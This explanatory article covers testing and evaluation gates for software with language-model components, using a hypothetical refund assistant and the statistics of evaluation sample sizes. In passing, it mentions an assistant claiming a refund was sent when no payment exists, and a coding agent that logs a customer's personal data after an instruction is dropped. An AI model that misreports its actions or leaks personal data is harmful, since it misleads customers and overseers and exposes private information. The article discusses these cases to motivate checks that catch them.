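# Verification and validation of AI-assisted software beyond unit tests

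## Software with learned components and the checks before release

Software verification and validation checks whether a program meets its specification and its users' needs. Much of this work happens before release. Its best-known tool is the unit test, an automatic check that one small piece of code returns the expected result for a given input. Unit tests work well for code that follows written rules, but much less well for a *learned component*, a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a spam filter, a speech recogniser or a large language model. Teams that ship software with such components therefore also score them on example inputs, have people read their outputs, and release new versions to a small share of users first. It is harder to determine how much these additional checks catch and how much checking a given change needs.

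### One name for two things

"AI-assisted software" can mean a program that uses a model when it runs, such as a shop's website that calls a language model to answer customers. It can also mean a program that a model wrote. For example, a coding agent (a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the errors) may write a payroll system that uses no model and always computes the same total from the same salaries.

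The behaviour of software that contains a model is hard to determine, even after release. If a model wrote the software instead, the product is usually ordinary code that ordinary tests can check, but nobody may have understood the code, and the tests may be poor if the same model wrote them. For this reason, *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026), a framework for companies adopting coding agents, calls for people to review AI-written tests as well as AI-written code. Many products both contain a model and are written with the help of one, so both concerns apply.

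### A refund assistant

An online shop might have a refund assistant in which a language model reads each customer's message and chooses one of five actions: pay a refund, offer a replacement, ask a question, refuse, or pass the conversation to an employee. If the model chooses a refund, ordinary code computes the amount. In this example, the shop's written policy refunds the full price within 30 days of delivery, less 15% if the customer has opened the box, and nothing after that.

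Here is a unit test for the code that computes the amount, with a price of $80, a return on day 12 and an opened box:

```
assert amount_owed(price=80, days=12, opened=True) == 68
```

Anyone can check this by hand, since 15% of 80 is 12. Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of course slides from 2023, divides a software test into a controlled environment, a call with some inputs, and the expected output. The refund test has all three. The slides also recommend testing at the edges of a range, where errors often occur, so a careful engineer adds tests for day 30 and day 31. After a handful of such tests, little in the function is left to go wrong, because the same few lines handle every day from 1 to 30.

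A tester can try the same thing on the model with this customer message: "Left earbud crackles. Second pair this has happened with. Can you please just sort it out?"

```
assert choose_action(message) == ???
```

When a customer could acceptably be offered a refund, a replacement, or a choice between the two, a test that expects only one of these responses will fail on good behaviour. Testers call the difficulty of saying what the right output is the oracle problem. Even a test that accepts all three responses may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, because the model may refuse a customer it would have helped earlier. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that language models can return slightly different outputs for identical inputs even with the randomness setting at zero, because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests.

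A passing test covers only the one customer message it uses. No written rule connects that result to another customer's message making the same complaint in Portuguese or with three typos. More tests of the same form would cover only more individual messages.

Unit tests are still useful for the code around the model. They can confirm that the program accepts only the five permitted actions and that no payment exceeds the figure from `amount_owed`, but they would also pass if the model refused every customer.

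### The vocabulary

NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, which describes the agency's independent checking of its software, gives the standard definitions. *Verification* checks whether engineers are building the product right, meaning that the software meets its written requirements. *Validation* checks whether they are building the right product, meaning one that does what its users need in the setting where they use it. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits these two questions to the computer scientist Barry Boehm. For example, the refund code passes verification because it deducts 15% for an opened box, as the policy requires. But a customer has to open the box to discover that the earbuds crackle, so charging for that is a validation failure, which no test derived from the policy will find.

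An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For the $68, it is the policy plus some arithmetic. For the choice of action, it could be a support manager's judgement, a list of acceptable actions the manager wrote beforehand, or a second language model with marking instructions.

An *evaluation set* is a fixed collection of inputs, with a way to score the outputs. The shop might use 200 old customer messages, each with its acceptable actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls each case a task, each attempt at it a trial, and whatever scores the attempt a *grader*. One of the guide's worked examples is a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the shop's records to see that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, because an assistant can write that the money is on its way when no payment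 exists. The code also checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100. A *model judge*, meaning a language model used as a grader, marks whether the replies showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and rested on the actual policy.

Anthropic also advises teams to include cases where the behaviour being tested should not occur. If all 200 of the shop's messages came from customers with valid claims, an assistant that refunded everybody would get a perfect score.

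A *regression test* is a repeated check that a change has not broken something that worked before. If the assistant once paid the same customer twice, the team fixes the fault, keeps the conversation and reruns it at every later change. For learned components, slides from Carnegie Mellon University suggest collecting the most important inputs and expecting very high accuracy on them, which they call the closest equivalent to unit tests. Their example is "call mom", said to a voice assistant. At the shop, it could be any message about a battery catching fire, which must always go to an employee.

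*Human review* covers two different activities. An engineer reads a change to the assistant before it is merged, and a support manager reads the conversations the changed assistant then has with customers.

A *gate* is a check that a change must pass before the team merges or releases it. For example, the shop could block any version that picks an acceptable action in fewer than 95% of cases, though choosing that threshold well takes some statistics. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for language-model applications whose outcome is to promote the new version, hold it, or roll back to the old one.

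In a *staged release*, a few users get the new version first, and the team widens the group only if the measurements stay good. The shop might route one conversation in a hundred to the new assistant for two days.

### From a proposed change to full release

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to offer a replacement before a refund. Somebody adds one sentence to the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each customer's message. Teams order the pre-release checks differently, and small teams skip some, but a fairly full sequence looks like this.

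1. The author of the change tries a few messages by hand and decides whether it is ready for anyone else to see. Some organisations also sort changes into risk tiers at this point, so that the more dangerous ones get stricter checks.
2. A server runs the unit tests, along with programs that inspect the code without running it. One failure stops the change automatically. In this case everything passes, because the new sentence is not code.
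3. A colleague reads the change, perhaps with comments from a model alongside, and either approves it or sends it back. With approval, the author can merge it into the team's shared version of the program.
4. The server runs the new assistant on the evaluation set and the regression cases, with several trials per message because the outputs vary. Graders score the results and the gate compares them with the threshold. Software makes the decision, but people chose the cases, the graders and the threshold.
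5. The support manager reads a sample of the conversations, ideally the ones where the old and new versions behaved differently. The manager can stop the release even if the score went up. This is the first point in the sequence where somebody who knows the customers looks at what they would actually receive.
6. Employees use the new version themselves, and whoever owns the product decides whether customers should have it.
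7. The staged release begins. An automatic rule brings back the old version if, say, complaints pass a set limit. Otherwise the engineer in charge widens the release until everybody has the new version.

GitHub has described how it tested models for its coding assistant, Copilot, in late 2024, when it was adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. It ran more than 4,000 offline tests, most of them automated, before making any change to the live service. For some, engineers took around 100 code repositories that passed their tests, modified them so that the tests failed, and checked whether the model could fix the code. Other tests used a collection of more than 1,000 technical questions. Code could score the true-or-false questions, while a second language model marked answers to the harder ones and staff routinely audited its marking. GitHub also switched some employees to the new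 model for live use.

People sometimes had to decide which of two conflicting measurements mattered more. A candidate model might, for example, raise the share of suggestions that programmers accepted but respond more slowly. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same general arrangement as three layers, with evaluations offline, before production and in production.

Checking continues after full release. GitHub reran its offline tests every day against the models already in service. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations at every change to the assistant and every model upgrade, then monitoring live use for problems that nobody thought to include in the evaluation set.

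When a model has written the code, the sequence of checks is much the same, but the team relies more on the automatic tests and the colleague's review. Mandl and Mandl add restrictions on the agent: narrow permissions, a sandbox for running its code, a log of its actions, and a person's approval for any change close to the live system.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Models now write a large part of the world's new code. In the survey behind JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), conducted between May and July, more than 15,000 professional developers reported that agents had fully written an average of about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. According to The Next Web's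 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the JetBrains average rests on developers' own estimates in broad brackets, and Google and Anthropic are describing themselves while selling the tools. People still have to check all this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, identify code review as the bottleneck for firms with coding agents.

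The behaviour of a program with a model inside can change even when nobody touches its code. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, lists several causes: the provider releases a new version of the model, the team edits the prompt, or someone updates the documents that the assistant looks up. At the shop, a new model version might cause the assistant to require photographs of every broken item. If somebody in marketing uploads a page about a holiday returns offer, the assistant might tell customers they have 60 days to return an item when they have 30. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that providers sometimes update a model without giving it a new version number, so the shop might not know there is a change to test. Checks that run only when the code changes will not run after any of these updates.

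### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help in judging how well these checks work, and each has different uses. Theory can explain why a check must miss certain failures, but not how often those failures happen. Calculation can give the number of cases an evaluation set needs to reveal a drop in performance of a given size, provided the cases resemble real use. In experiments, researchers deliberately put errors, called *seeded faults*, into a program and count how many a check or a reviewer finds. They also score programs on *held-out tests*, which the builder never sees. Experiments are the best way to establish cause, though the faults and the working conditions are often artificial.

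Code repositories record what teams did on real projects, usually without enough detail to explain why. Surveys add the reasons, but respondents often misremember or describe themselves too favorably. An incident report proves that a failure can get past a set of checks, but gives little evidence of how often this happens, since hardly anyone writes up the releases that went well. Official rules show what a regulator requires of a risky product, not whether those requirements prevent harm. Company records, such as Meta's on scaling checks by predicted risk, can show a method working at full scale, but only in a single firm that is reporting on itself.

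## Why unit tests say little about a learned component

Unit tests implicitly depend on someone being able to state the correct output, and on a specification that determines it. They also depend on the program treating similar inputs similarly, the same input always producing the same output, and a change to one part leaving the rest unaffected. A learned component violates each of these assumptions to some extent. The problems are separate, so a team can solve one and still face the others. For example, a model that always returned identical outputs for identical inputs would still have no full specification.

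### Nobody can state the one right output

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares every practical oracle with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. For the customer whose earbuds crackle, a test that expects only "replacement" is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a refund, which is also correct. A test that accepts any of the five actions is complete but unsound, because it wrongly accepts a refusal.

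An exact-match unit test needs a single expected output. Many inputs to a learned component do not have one, because several outputs would be acceptable or because competent people disagree about which is right. Such a test will therefore reject some good behaviour. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists four properties of language models that make this problem worse: open-ended outputs, several valid answers to one input, sensitivity to context, and variation between runs. Hiring people to label the answers may not solve it, since the labellers may also disagree.

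Someone may still be able to judge the outputs. The support manager may spot a rude reply immediately, even without being able to say beforehand what a good one looks like. Some inputs, such as the battery fire that must go to an employee, also have one clear answer. Barr and colleagues call an oracle that gives answers for only some inputs a *partial oracle*, and this is often the best a team can get.

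### The training data stand in for a specification

Attempts to write down the right action for every kind of complaint tend to fail. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, explains that people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the behaviour they want in program logic without relying on data. If the shop could write complete rules for reading complaints, it could program those rules and drop the model.

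A learned component cannot be completely verified without a complete specification. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) make this argument in *Testing ML-based Systems* about software that detects objects in road traffic or along railway lines, where nobody can describe every situation in advance. They conclude that validation has to matter more.

Developers fill the gap with examples. They train a model to sort complaints using old complaints and the actions employees took, then score it on other examples of the same kind. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the data become the oracle, and that the data may misrepresent the problem. If the shop's employees used to refuse anyone who wrote angrily, a model that copies them gets a perfect score.

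Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, looked for wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that vision researchers use as a benchmark. They ran four well-known image classifiers on 50,000 pictures, each with one official label out of a thousand. For 2,269 pictures, or 4.5%, none of the four had the official label among its five best guesses. Some labels overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "tub" and "bathtub", so a unit test that required "notebook" could fail a model for correctly recognising a laptop. The 2,269 pictures are only candidates for bad labels, because four models trained on the same photographs may also make the same mistakes.

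A learned component can still have a partial specification. For example, the shop's written 30-day requirement applies equally to the model's choice of action and the code that computes the amount.

### One test no longer covers its neighbours

In an exercise from Carnegie Mellon University's slides on model testing, students test a function that returns the next calendar date. The tester divides the dates into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, such as days 1 to 28 or months with 30 days, and tests only one date from each. Generalizing from that date to its whole class assumes that the same instructions handle every date in the class in the same way. A programmer can check this assumption by reading the code.

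Reading a neural network's code does not show how it will treat an input. Grossmann and colleagues observe that the code is generic and fairly simple. The behaviour comes from the parameters set during training, which people usually cannot follow and which are nearly impossible to test systematically. In a plain network, a message about earbuds and a message about a burning battery run through the same arithmetic, so their shared path does not show that the network will treat them the same way. Testers therefore have to measure how far a pass on one message extends to others.

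A model can give different answers to two inputs that look equivalent to a person. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) asked an older version of GPT-4 whether one statement followed from another. It correctly answered that the statement neither followed from the other nor conflicted with it, but changed its answer when they paraphrased the input.

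Learned components generalise, but a tester cannot tell from one passing test where the generalisation stops. The Carnegie Mellon slides therefore keep equivalence classes and boundary values but use them to choose groups of examples instead of single tests. At the shop, that would mean collecting a hundred messages with typos instead of one.

### A pass is one draw

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for agents, identifies two assumptions behind ordinary tests, that the same input produces the same output and that a test either passes or fails. When outputs vary, each message has some probability of getting an acceptable action, and running the test once samples only one outcome. If the assistant mishandles the earbuds message three times in ten, a test that runs it once will pass 70% of the time.

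Unit tests can also block a release when the assistant has got no worse. Suppose the shop has 50 such tests and the assistant passes each one 98% of the time, independently. The chance that it passes all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a gate that requires every test to pass would block the release nearly two times in three.

Cho and colleagues took 99,099 pairs of inputs on which a model had failed a consistency check and ran each pair nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 8% never failed again, but 62% failed on at least six of the ten, so most of the failures were not due to chance alone. The researchers reran only the failures, so it is unknown how many of the original passes were due to chance.

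This is the easiest of the five problems to work around. A team can run each case several times and require a pass rate, though *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that general-purpose tools such as PyTest have no native support for checks over repeated runs. The team can use statistics to decide how many runs and cases it needs. But running one customer message a hundred times only gives a more precise pass rate for that message, and doesn't show how the component will handle the different messages other customers write.

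### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues summarized *entanglement* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about prediction systems that combine many input signals, well before language models became common in products. If the values of one signal shift, the importance of all the others may shift too. Adding or removing a signal, changing a training setting, or selecting data differently can have the same effect.

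A passing test is evidence about a learned component as it was when the test ran. A change to any of the component's inputs, data or settings may alter any of its outputs, so every earlier test needs to be rerun after each change. In ordinary code, a team can often rerun only the tests that depend on the edited file, but that shortcut is unsafe for a learned component.

Even correcting an error in a model's input can make its output worse. One of the paper's examples is an input signal that has been wrong for so long that the model has adapted to the error. At the shop, another system might supply a fraud score that is always too high. The author of the prompt notices too many refusals and tells the assistant to be lenient. When somebody later fixes the fraud score, the assistant starts paying dishonest claims, although nobody has changed the assistant.

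Updating a model can break cases that the old version got right, which are called *negative flips*. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for them by comparing successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each update broke 10 to 17 of these. Random sampling was not the cause, because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, but no single sign worked best for every task and update, so a team has no reliable way to rerun only the cases at risk.

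These are small models, but the pattern also appears in a commercial one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports on language models that judge the relevance of search results. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the results that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

The slogan is an exaggeration, since about 94% of those correct judgements were still correct after the update. Entanglement limits what a team can assume after a change, but it doesn't show that most changes do harm.

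### Three partial remedies

Testers have ways to check a program without knowing the exact right output. They ask something easier.

*Property-based testing* starts from a rule that every output must satisfy. For the refund assistant, the rule could be that it never chooses a refund for an order delivered more than 30 days ago. A program then generates, say, 5,000 combinations of products, delivery dates and complaints, runs the assistant on each, and reports every case that breaks the rule. Nobody has to decide the best action for each case. The test would catch an assistant that refunds an order 45 days after delivery because the customer told a moving story, but it would miss one that keeps asking for an order number the customer has already given, because the rule always permits asking a question.

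Generated inputs also need to be plausible. Carnegie Mellon's slides illustrate the weakness of purely random inputs by testing the date function on the year 488867101. Random letters are no more useful as customer complaints, so somebody has to write a generator of plausible messages, and it will produce only the kinds of message its author thought of.

*Metamorphic testing*, which Terragni traces to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, compares the outputs for two related inputs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes in a known way, or stays the same. In symbols, a metamorphic relation has the form

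Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the program, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For a function that squares numbers, if x₂ = −x₁, the two outputs must be equal. A tester can check that without knowing the square of anything.

On the refund assistant, the procedure would go like this:

1. Take the message about the crackling earbuds and record the assistant's action.
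2. Have a program add three typos to the message.
3. Run the assistant on the new version.
4. Report a violation if the two actions differ.

Another relation could require the outcome to change. For example, if the delivery date moves from day 12 to day 45, the assistant should no longer give a refund. The typo test would catch an assistant that helps fluent writers and refuses careless typists, but it would miss one that wrongly refuses both. It can also raise false alarms, for example when one customer gets a refund and the other a replacement and both are acceptable.

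Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations and four language tasks. The models violated the relation in 18% of the tests. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Many of the false alarms came from transformations that changed the meaning of the input, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". This cannot happen with the squaring function, because negating a number is an exact operation.

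Their data included official answers, so they could also count the errors the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's first answer was wrong, and in about 10%, the relation failed and the first answer was wrong as well. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong first answers. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the first answer was right, so an ordinary labelled test of that input would have passed. All three models are now old, and the percentages would probably differ for current ones. Metamorphic testing will still miss consistent errors, because it checks only whether the relation holds. Terragni recommends that teams write five to ten relations for their own system and track how the failure rate changes when the model or the prompt changes.

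*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same input and compares the outputs. For the date function, the second implementation can be an established library, so a disagreement almost certainly means the new code is wrong. No such reference exists for reading complaints. The shop can still run the old and new versions of its assistant on 10,000 past messages, or compare models from two providers, and have the support manager read only the cases where the answers differ. This would catch a new version that has begun refusing people who received the earbuds as a gift, but not an error that both versions share, such as one caused by an outdated returns page they both look up.

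### Ordinary software has gaps too

A sceptical engineer could reply that none of this is new. Barr and colleagues found that most testing in industry was done without formal specifications or automated oracles, and that practitioners do not often write specifications at all. Carnegie Mellon illustrates a missing oracle with a function that factors numbers, which involves no machine learning. Ordinary programs can also behave differently from run to run when processes compete, and a careless global variable can make distant parts of a system depend on each other. Engineers still find unit tests useful despite these problems.

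The engineer is mostly right about oracles and specifications, where the difference is one of degree. The requirements for a payroll program may exist only in people's heads, but a programmer had to settle each case to write the code, and a tester can ask what was decided. But nobody decided what the refund assistant should do with a sarcastic complaint in Portuguese. Variation and entanglement also differ in degree. Engineers usually treat variation in ordinary code as a defect and try to remove it, whereas it is part of a language model's normal operation. Entanglement is far harder to contain in a model because no module boundaries separate the handling of one kind of message from another.

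The loss of equivalence classes is different in kind. However messy the payroll program is, a tester can trace its instructions to find which inputs it treats the same way. A tester cannot get a comparable list of cases from a model's parameters. This also changes how developers can use a failing test. Terragni notes that in ordinary software, a developer can trace a failure to a place in the code and fix it there. Fixing a failure in a language model may require a new prompt, a filter or more training, and any of these could break cases that used to work. Grossmann and colleagues add that developers cannot easily repair a deep network at a single point and may have to rebuild the whole model.

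Equivalence classes still work for code that a model wrote, because a tester can inspect its instructions and paths. The weak point is the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, warns that two assertions can look identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other only a model's guess. If the same model wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same misreading.

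### What unit tests remain good for

A product that contains a model is still mostly ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. The refund assistant has code that looks up the order, interprets the model's reply, pays the customer and records the payment. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends unit tests for every deterministic part of an agent, including its tools and memory. One sample test checks whether a user can access another user's stored data.

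Unit tests can even cover the code that deals with the model's outputs. The tester replaces the model with a few lines that return a fixed reply:

```
def fake_model(message):
    return "REFUND $500 TODAY"

assert handle(message, model=fake_model) == "pass_to_employee"
```

The right output is clear here because the shop can decide that any reply outside the five permitted actions goes to an employee. Other fake replies could be empty, contain two actions, or request a refund on somebody else's order. With the real model, a tester might wait months for one of these to appear.

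Teams could do much more to test the code whose behaviour depends on a model's output. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined this code in ten popular open-source agent systems. The projects' own tests ran an average of 44% of its lines and caught 33.6% of the faults the researchers seeded in it. The share of faults caught ranged from under 4% to 71% across projects. The best project, Kimi Code, had reusable helpers for building realistic fake replies and simulated environments for the agent to work in.

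The researchers also sampled 700 decision points in this code. Policy checks, such as whether an action is allowed, had the best coverage, but the tests exercised every outcome in only half of them. For error recovery, the figure was about 18%. The researchers then generated new tests to fill the gaps and found 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown, and the projects' developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. Better unit tests can therefore find real faults, but tests from the same generator detected only 43 of 250 historical bugs in this kind of code, so even the surrounding code needs other checks.

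Permissions and limits need a test on every route by which the model can act. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. If the refund assistant can pay customers through both the chat window and an email tool, the payment limit needs a unit test for each.

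## How an evaluation gate works and what it can detect

The shop could build a gate for its refund assistant in a few days. How reliably the gate detects that a new version is worse depends mostly on how many cases the evaluation set has and how accurately the graders mark them. With 200 messages, it will usually miss a drop of three percentage points.

### Building the gate

Suppose the shop draws 120 messages at random from last month's conversations. It adds 50 from conversations that went wrong, such as the one where the assistant paid a customer twice. The support manager writes another 30 about situations that are rare or have not come up yet, such as a battery fire or a customer who pastes in a forged approval from management. For every message, the manager lists the acceptable actions.

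The current assistant gets 114 of the random messages right, 41 of the past failures and 25 of the messages the manager invented, for a total of 180 out of 200, or 90%. The random messages give the best estimate of accuracy for ordinary customers, which is 95%. The total is lower because the shop deliberately filled the rest of the set with hard cases, so it doesn't measure what customers experience. It is still useful for comparing two versions on the same messages.

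In its guidance on testing a coding agent's configuration, Anthropic suggests starting with a smaller set of 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with its accepted outcome. The team that owned each production incident then writes a permanent case for it.

Someone at the shop also tags each message by language, product, days since delivery and acceptable action. These tags define slices, which are groups of related cases that the shop will score separately. One message can belong to several slices.

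Code can do most of the grading by checking whether the assistant's action is on the manager's list. A model judge marks whether the reply explained the decision correctly. Separate scores help locate the cause of a failure. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a run in which a small model, Claude Haiku, scored 97% on staying faithful to its source documents and 60% on getting the numbers right. The errors apparently came from calculation rather than from reading the documents, so De Jesus recommends a calculator or a stronger model over better document search. The run had only ten questions, so the result is only suggestive.

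### A floor or a comparison

The shop could require a fixed minimum score or require the new version to do at least as well as the current one.

A floor is easy to explain, but it is also easy to set too high or too low. If the shop required 95% on the whole set, it would block the version its customers already use, which scores 90%. If it required 85%, a new version could drop to 86% and still pass. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* has the second problem. Its floor for successful answers was 80%, although the system had scored around 92% to 95% before the study began, so the score could have dropped ten points and still stayed above the floor.

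That gate had five targets, covering successful answers, memory of earlier turns, response time, safety and evidence citation. It promoted a version that met all five and rolled back any version that fell below 70% of a target, such as 56% where the target was 80%. An engineer reviewed anything in between. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two versions outright, and without the evidence target it would have promoted both. This is one developer's account of one system, but it is a good argument for scoring several qualities separately.

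Comparing each candidate with the current version sets a standard based on what the assistant can already do. Quality can still decline gradually, because five releases may each lose one point, too little to notice each time. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with an older version, say from a year ago. For the few cases where a failure could hurt somebody, such as the battery fire, it should keep an absolute requirement, however well the current version performs.

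### What sets off a run

The evaluation should run whenever the model version, the prompt, a document or the code that assembles the model's input changes, because any of these changes can alter the assistant's behaviour. A nightly run catches unannounced updates by the model's provider.

Anthropic gives an invented example of why the instructions deserve this treatment. At an insurer, a coding agent's instruction file tells it not to log the contents of requests or responses, because they may contain personal data. Somebody shortens the file and drops that line, which looks redundant because another safeguard already keeps tagged personal fields out of the logs. The change triggers the evaluation, and the agent now logs a whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The existing policy script passes because nobody tagged that field, but a check written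 for this specific risk fails and blocks the change.

The graders can change too. If the shop upgrades its model judge, a difference between this month's score and last month's may come from the new judge. To compare the two versions, the shop would have to score the old version's replies again with the new judge.

### GitHub's gate for leaked credentials

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (2026) describes a gate for secret scanning, a product that warns developers when they have committed a password or access key to a code repository. Many harmless strings look like keys, so GitHub wanted a language model to filter out the false alarms.

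If the filter lets a false alarm through, a developer wastes a few minutes, but if it suppresses a warning about a real key, an attacker may find the key first. GitHub therefore limited how far *recall*, the share of real keys that the system still reports, could fall. Among the configurations that stayed within this limit and were fast and cheap enough to run, it chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

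It was hard to find out which old alerts had been false, because developers dismiss alerts for different reasons. The string may have been harmless, or the developer may have replaced the key, accepted the risk, or cleared the alert to get on with other work. GitHub recommends reviewing important or ambiguous groups of cases by hand. The shop's records have the same problem, since an employee may have paid a late refund just to end a long argument.

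The engineers also kept messy real code in their test cases. A file often contains several strings that resemble keys, and the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong one. An evaluation set with one candidate per example would have hidden this error. The engineers reran the evaluation after every meaningful change, recorded the versions of the prompt, model and data, and changed one major thing at a time so they could tell what caused a difference in the results.

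The final configuration cut false alarms by 95% on the offline set and kept recall within the limit. GitHub did not publish the size of the set or the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how large a loss of recall the test might have missed. GitHub treated the result as enough to justify an online experiment, which seems about right.

### How far chance can move a score

The size of the set matters a lot. De Jesus reports a run in which Claude Sonnet correctly answered 81.3% of 150 questions about company filings. The gate required 85%, so the run failed. This account comes from Langfuse, the vendor whose evaluation software the gate uses.

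Another 150 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here runs from about 75% to 88%. The floor of 85% lies inside it, so the run does not establish that the model's true accuracy on such questions is below the floor.

A system with a true accuracy of 90% would fail this gate in about 3% of runs, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would pass in about 6%, so the gate separates the two well. Near the 85% floor, the result is mostly chance, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would pass about half the time.

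Failing the run may still have been sensible, because the best estimate was below the requirement and a wrong figure in a summary for a bank's client is expensive. But 150 questions are too few to justify treating 84% as unsafe and 86% as safe. De Jesus also reports that a specialised prompt raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 100% on a ten-question sample, a difference of one question, but says that only runs on the full set count as evidence for a release.

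To plan a comparison, the shop can turn the calculation around and ask how many cases it needs. If the current version has a true success rate of p₁, the new one has p₂, and each gets its own independent sample, the number of cases per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which two equally good versions look different. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. To detect a fall from 90% to 87%, the shop would need 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 cases per version. With 200 cases per version, it would detect the same fall only about 15% of the time.

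The difference appears squared in the denominator, which is why small falls are so expensive to detect:

| Fall from 90% to | Cases per version, separate samples | Cases if both versions share them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 85% | 680 | 350 |
| 87% | 1,770 | 890 |
| 89% | 14,750 | 7,400 |

### Two versions on the same cases

The numbers in the last column are smaller because two versions of an assistant tend to succeed and fail on the same messages. When both versions answer the same cases, much of the random variation from the choice of cases cancels out. These numbers are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results.

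Suppose that on the shop's 200 messages, the new version breaks 14 cases that the old one got right and fixes 6 that the old one got wrong, so the score falls from 90% to 86%. The other 180 messages had the same outcome both times, so they don't help determine which version is better. If the change made no real difference, each of the 20 messages that flipped would be equally likely to have flipped either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 12%. This is the p-value of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results. With two separate samples of 200 messages, the same four-point fall would have given a p-value of about 22%.

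By the usual 5% standard, the gate would not block this version, though a split of 15 to 5 would have been enough to block it. The shop's best estimate is still that the new version is four points worse, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about eight points to almost no change. A gate that blocks only statistically significant falls approves every release whose result is uncertain, and smaller test sets leave more results uncertain. The shop could instead approve a new version only if the interval excludes a fall of more than, say, two points. It would then need around a thousand cases to approve most versions that are exactly as good as the old one, even if only 7% of messages flip.

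In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on public leaderboards and found that the paired test needed fewer cases than the formula for separate samples, by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, large benchmarks often could not distinguish models ranked next to each other. On one with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

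That count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of questions on the same subject to succeed or fail together. All the formulas above assume independent cases. If the shop's set contains ten near-copies of the earbuds message, they provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

Kotawala also found that three of five popular planning formulas and calculators return a figure that people may mistakenly multiply by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. In one worked example, this error gives 515 cases when the correct number is 1,028.

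### Which cases broke

The interpretation of the fall also depends on whether the 14 broken messages have anything in common. If they are scattered across languages, products and types of complaint, the fall may be mostly due to chance. If all 14 come from the 25 messages in Portuguese, with none fixed, the p-value for that slice is about 0.0001, and the shop has found a serious fault that the overall score did not show.

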